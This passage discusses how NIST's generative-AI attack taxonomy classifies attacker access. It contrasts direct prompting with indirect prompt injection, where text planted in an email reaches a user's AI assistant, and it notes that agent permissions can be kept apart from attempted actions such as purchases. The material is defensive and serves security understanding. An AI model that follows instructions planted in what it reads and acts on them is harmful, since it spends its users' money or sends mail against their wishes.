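The part of the NIST report on generative AI also treats access differently. It has headings for the attacker's goals and capabilities, but none for knowledge. One of its main distinctions is between attackers who write to the model directly and those who put text where the model will read it, for example in an email to somebody who uses an AI assistant. The second kind of attacker may be unable to query the model or see its answers, and so may have less access than even the oracle or samples level of the 2015 grid. Like a person putting stickers on a stop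 sign, they can influence the model only through what it takes in from the world.

If the assistant can send emails or make purchases, an attacker may care more about its actions than its text. Its operators can limit the damage by controlling those actions separately. NIST's recent principles for managing agents' identities, as Biometric Update summarises them, separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. An attacker may then get the model to attempt a payment that does not go through.
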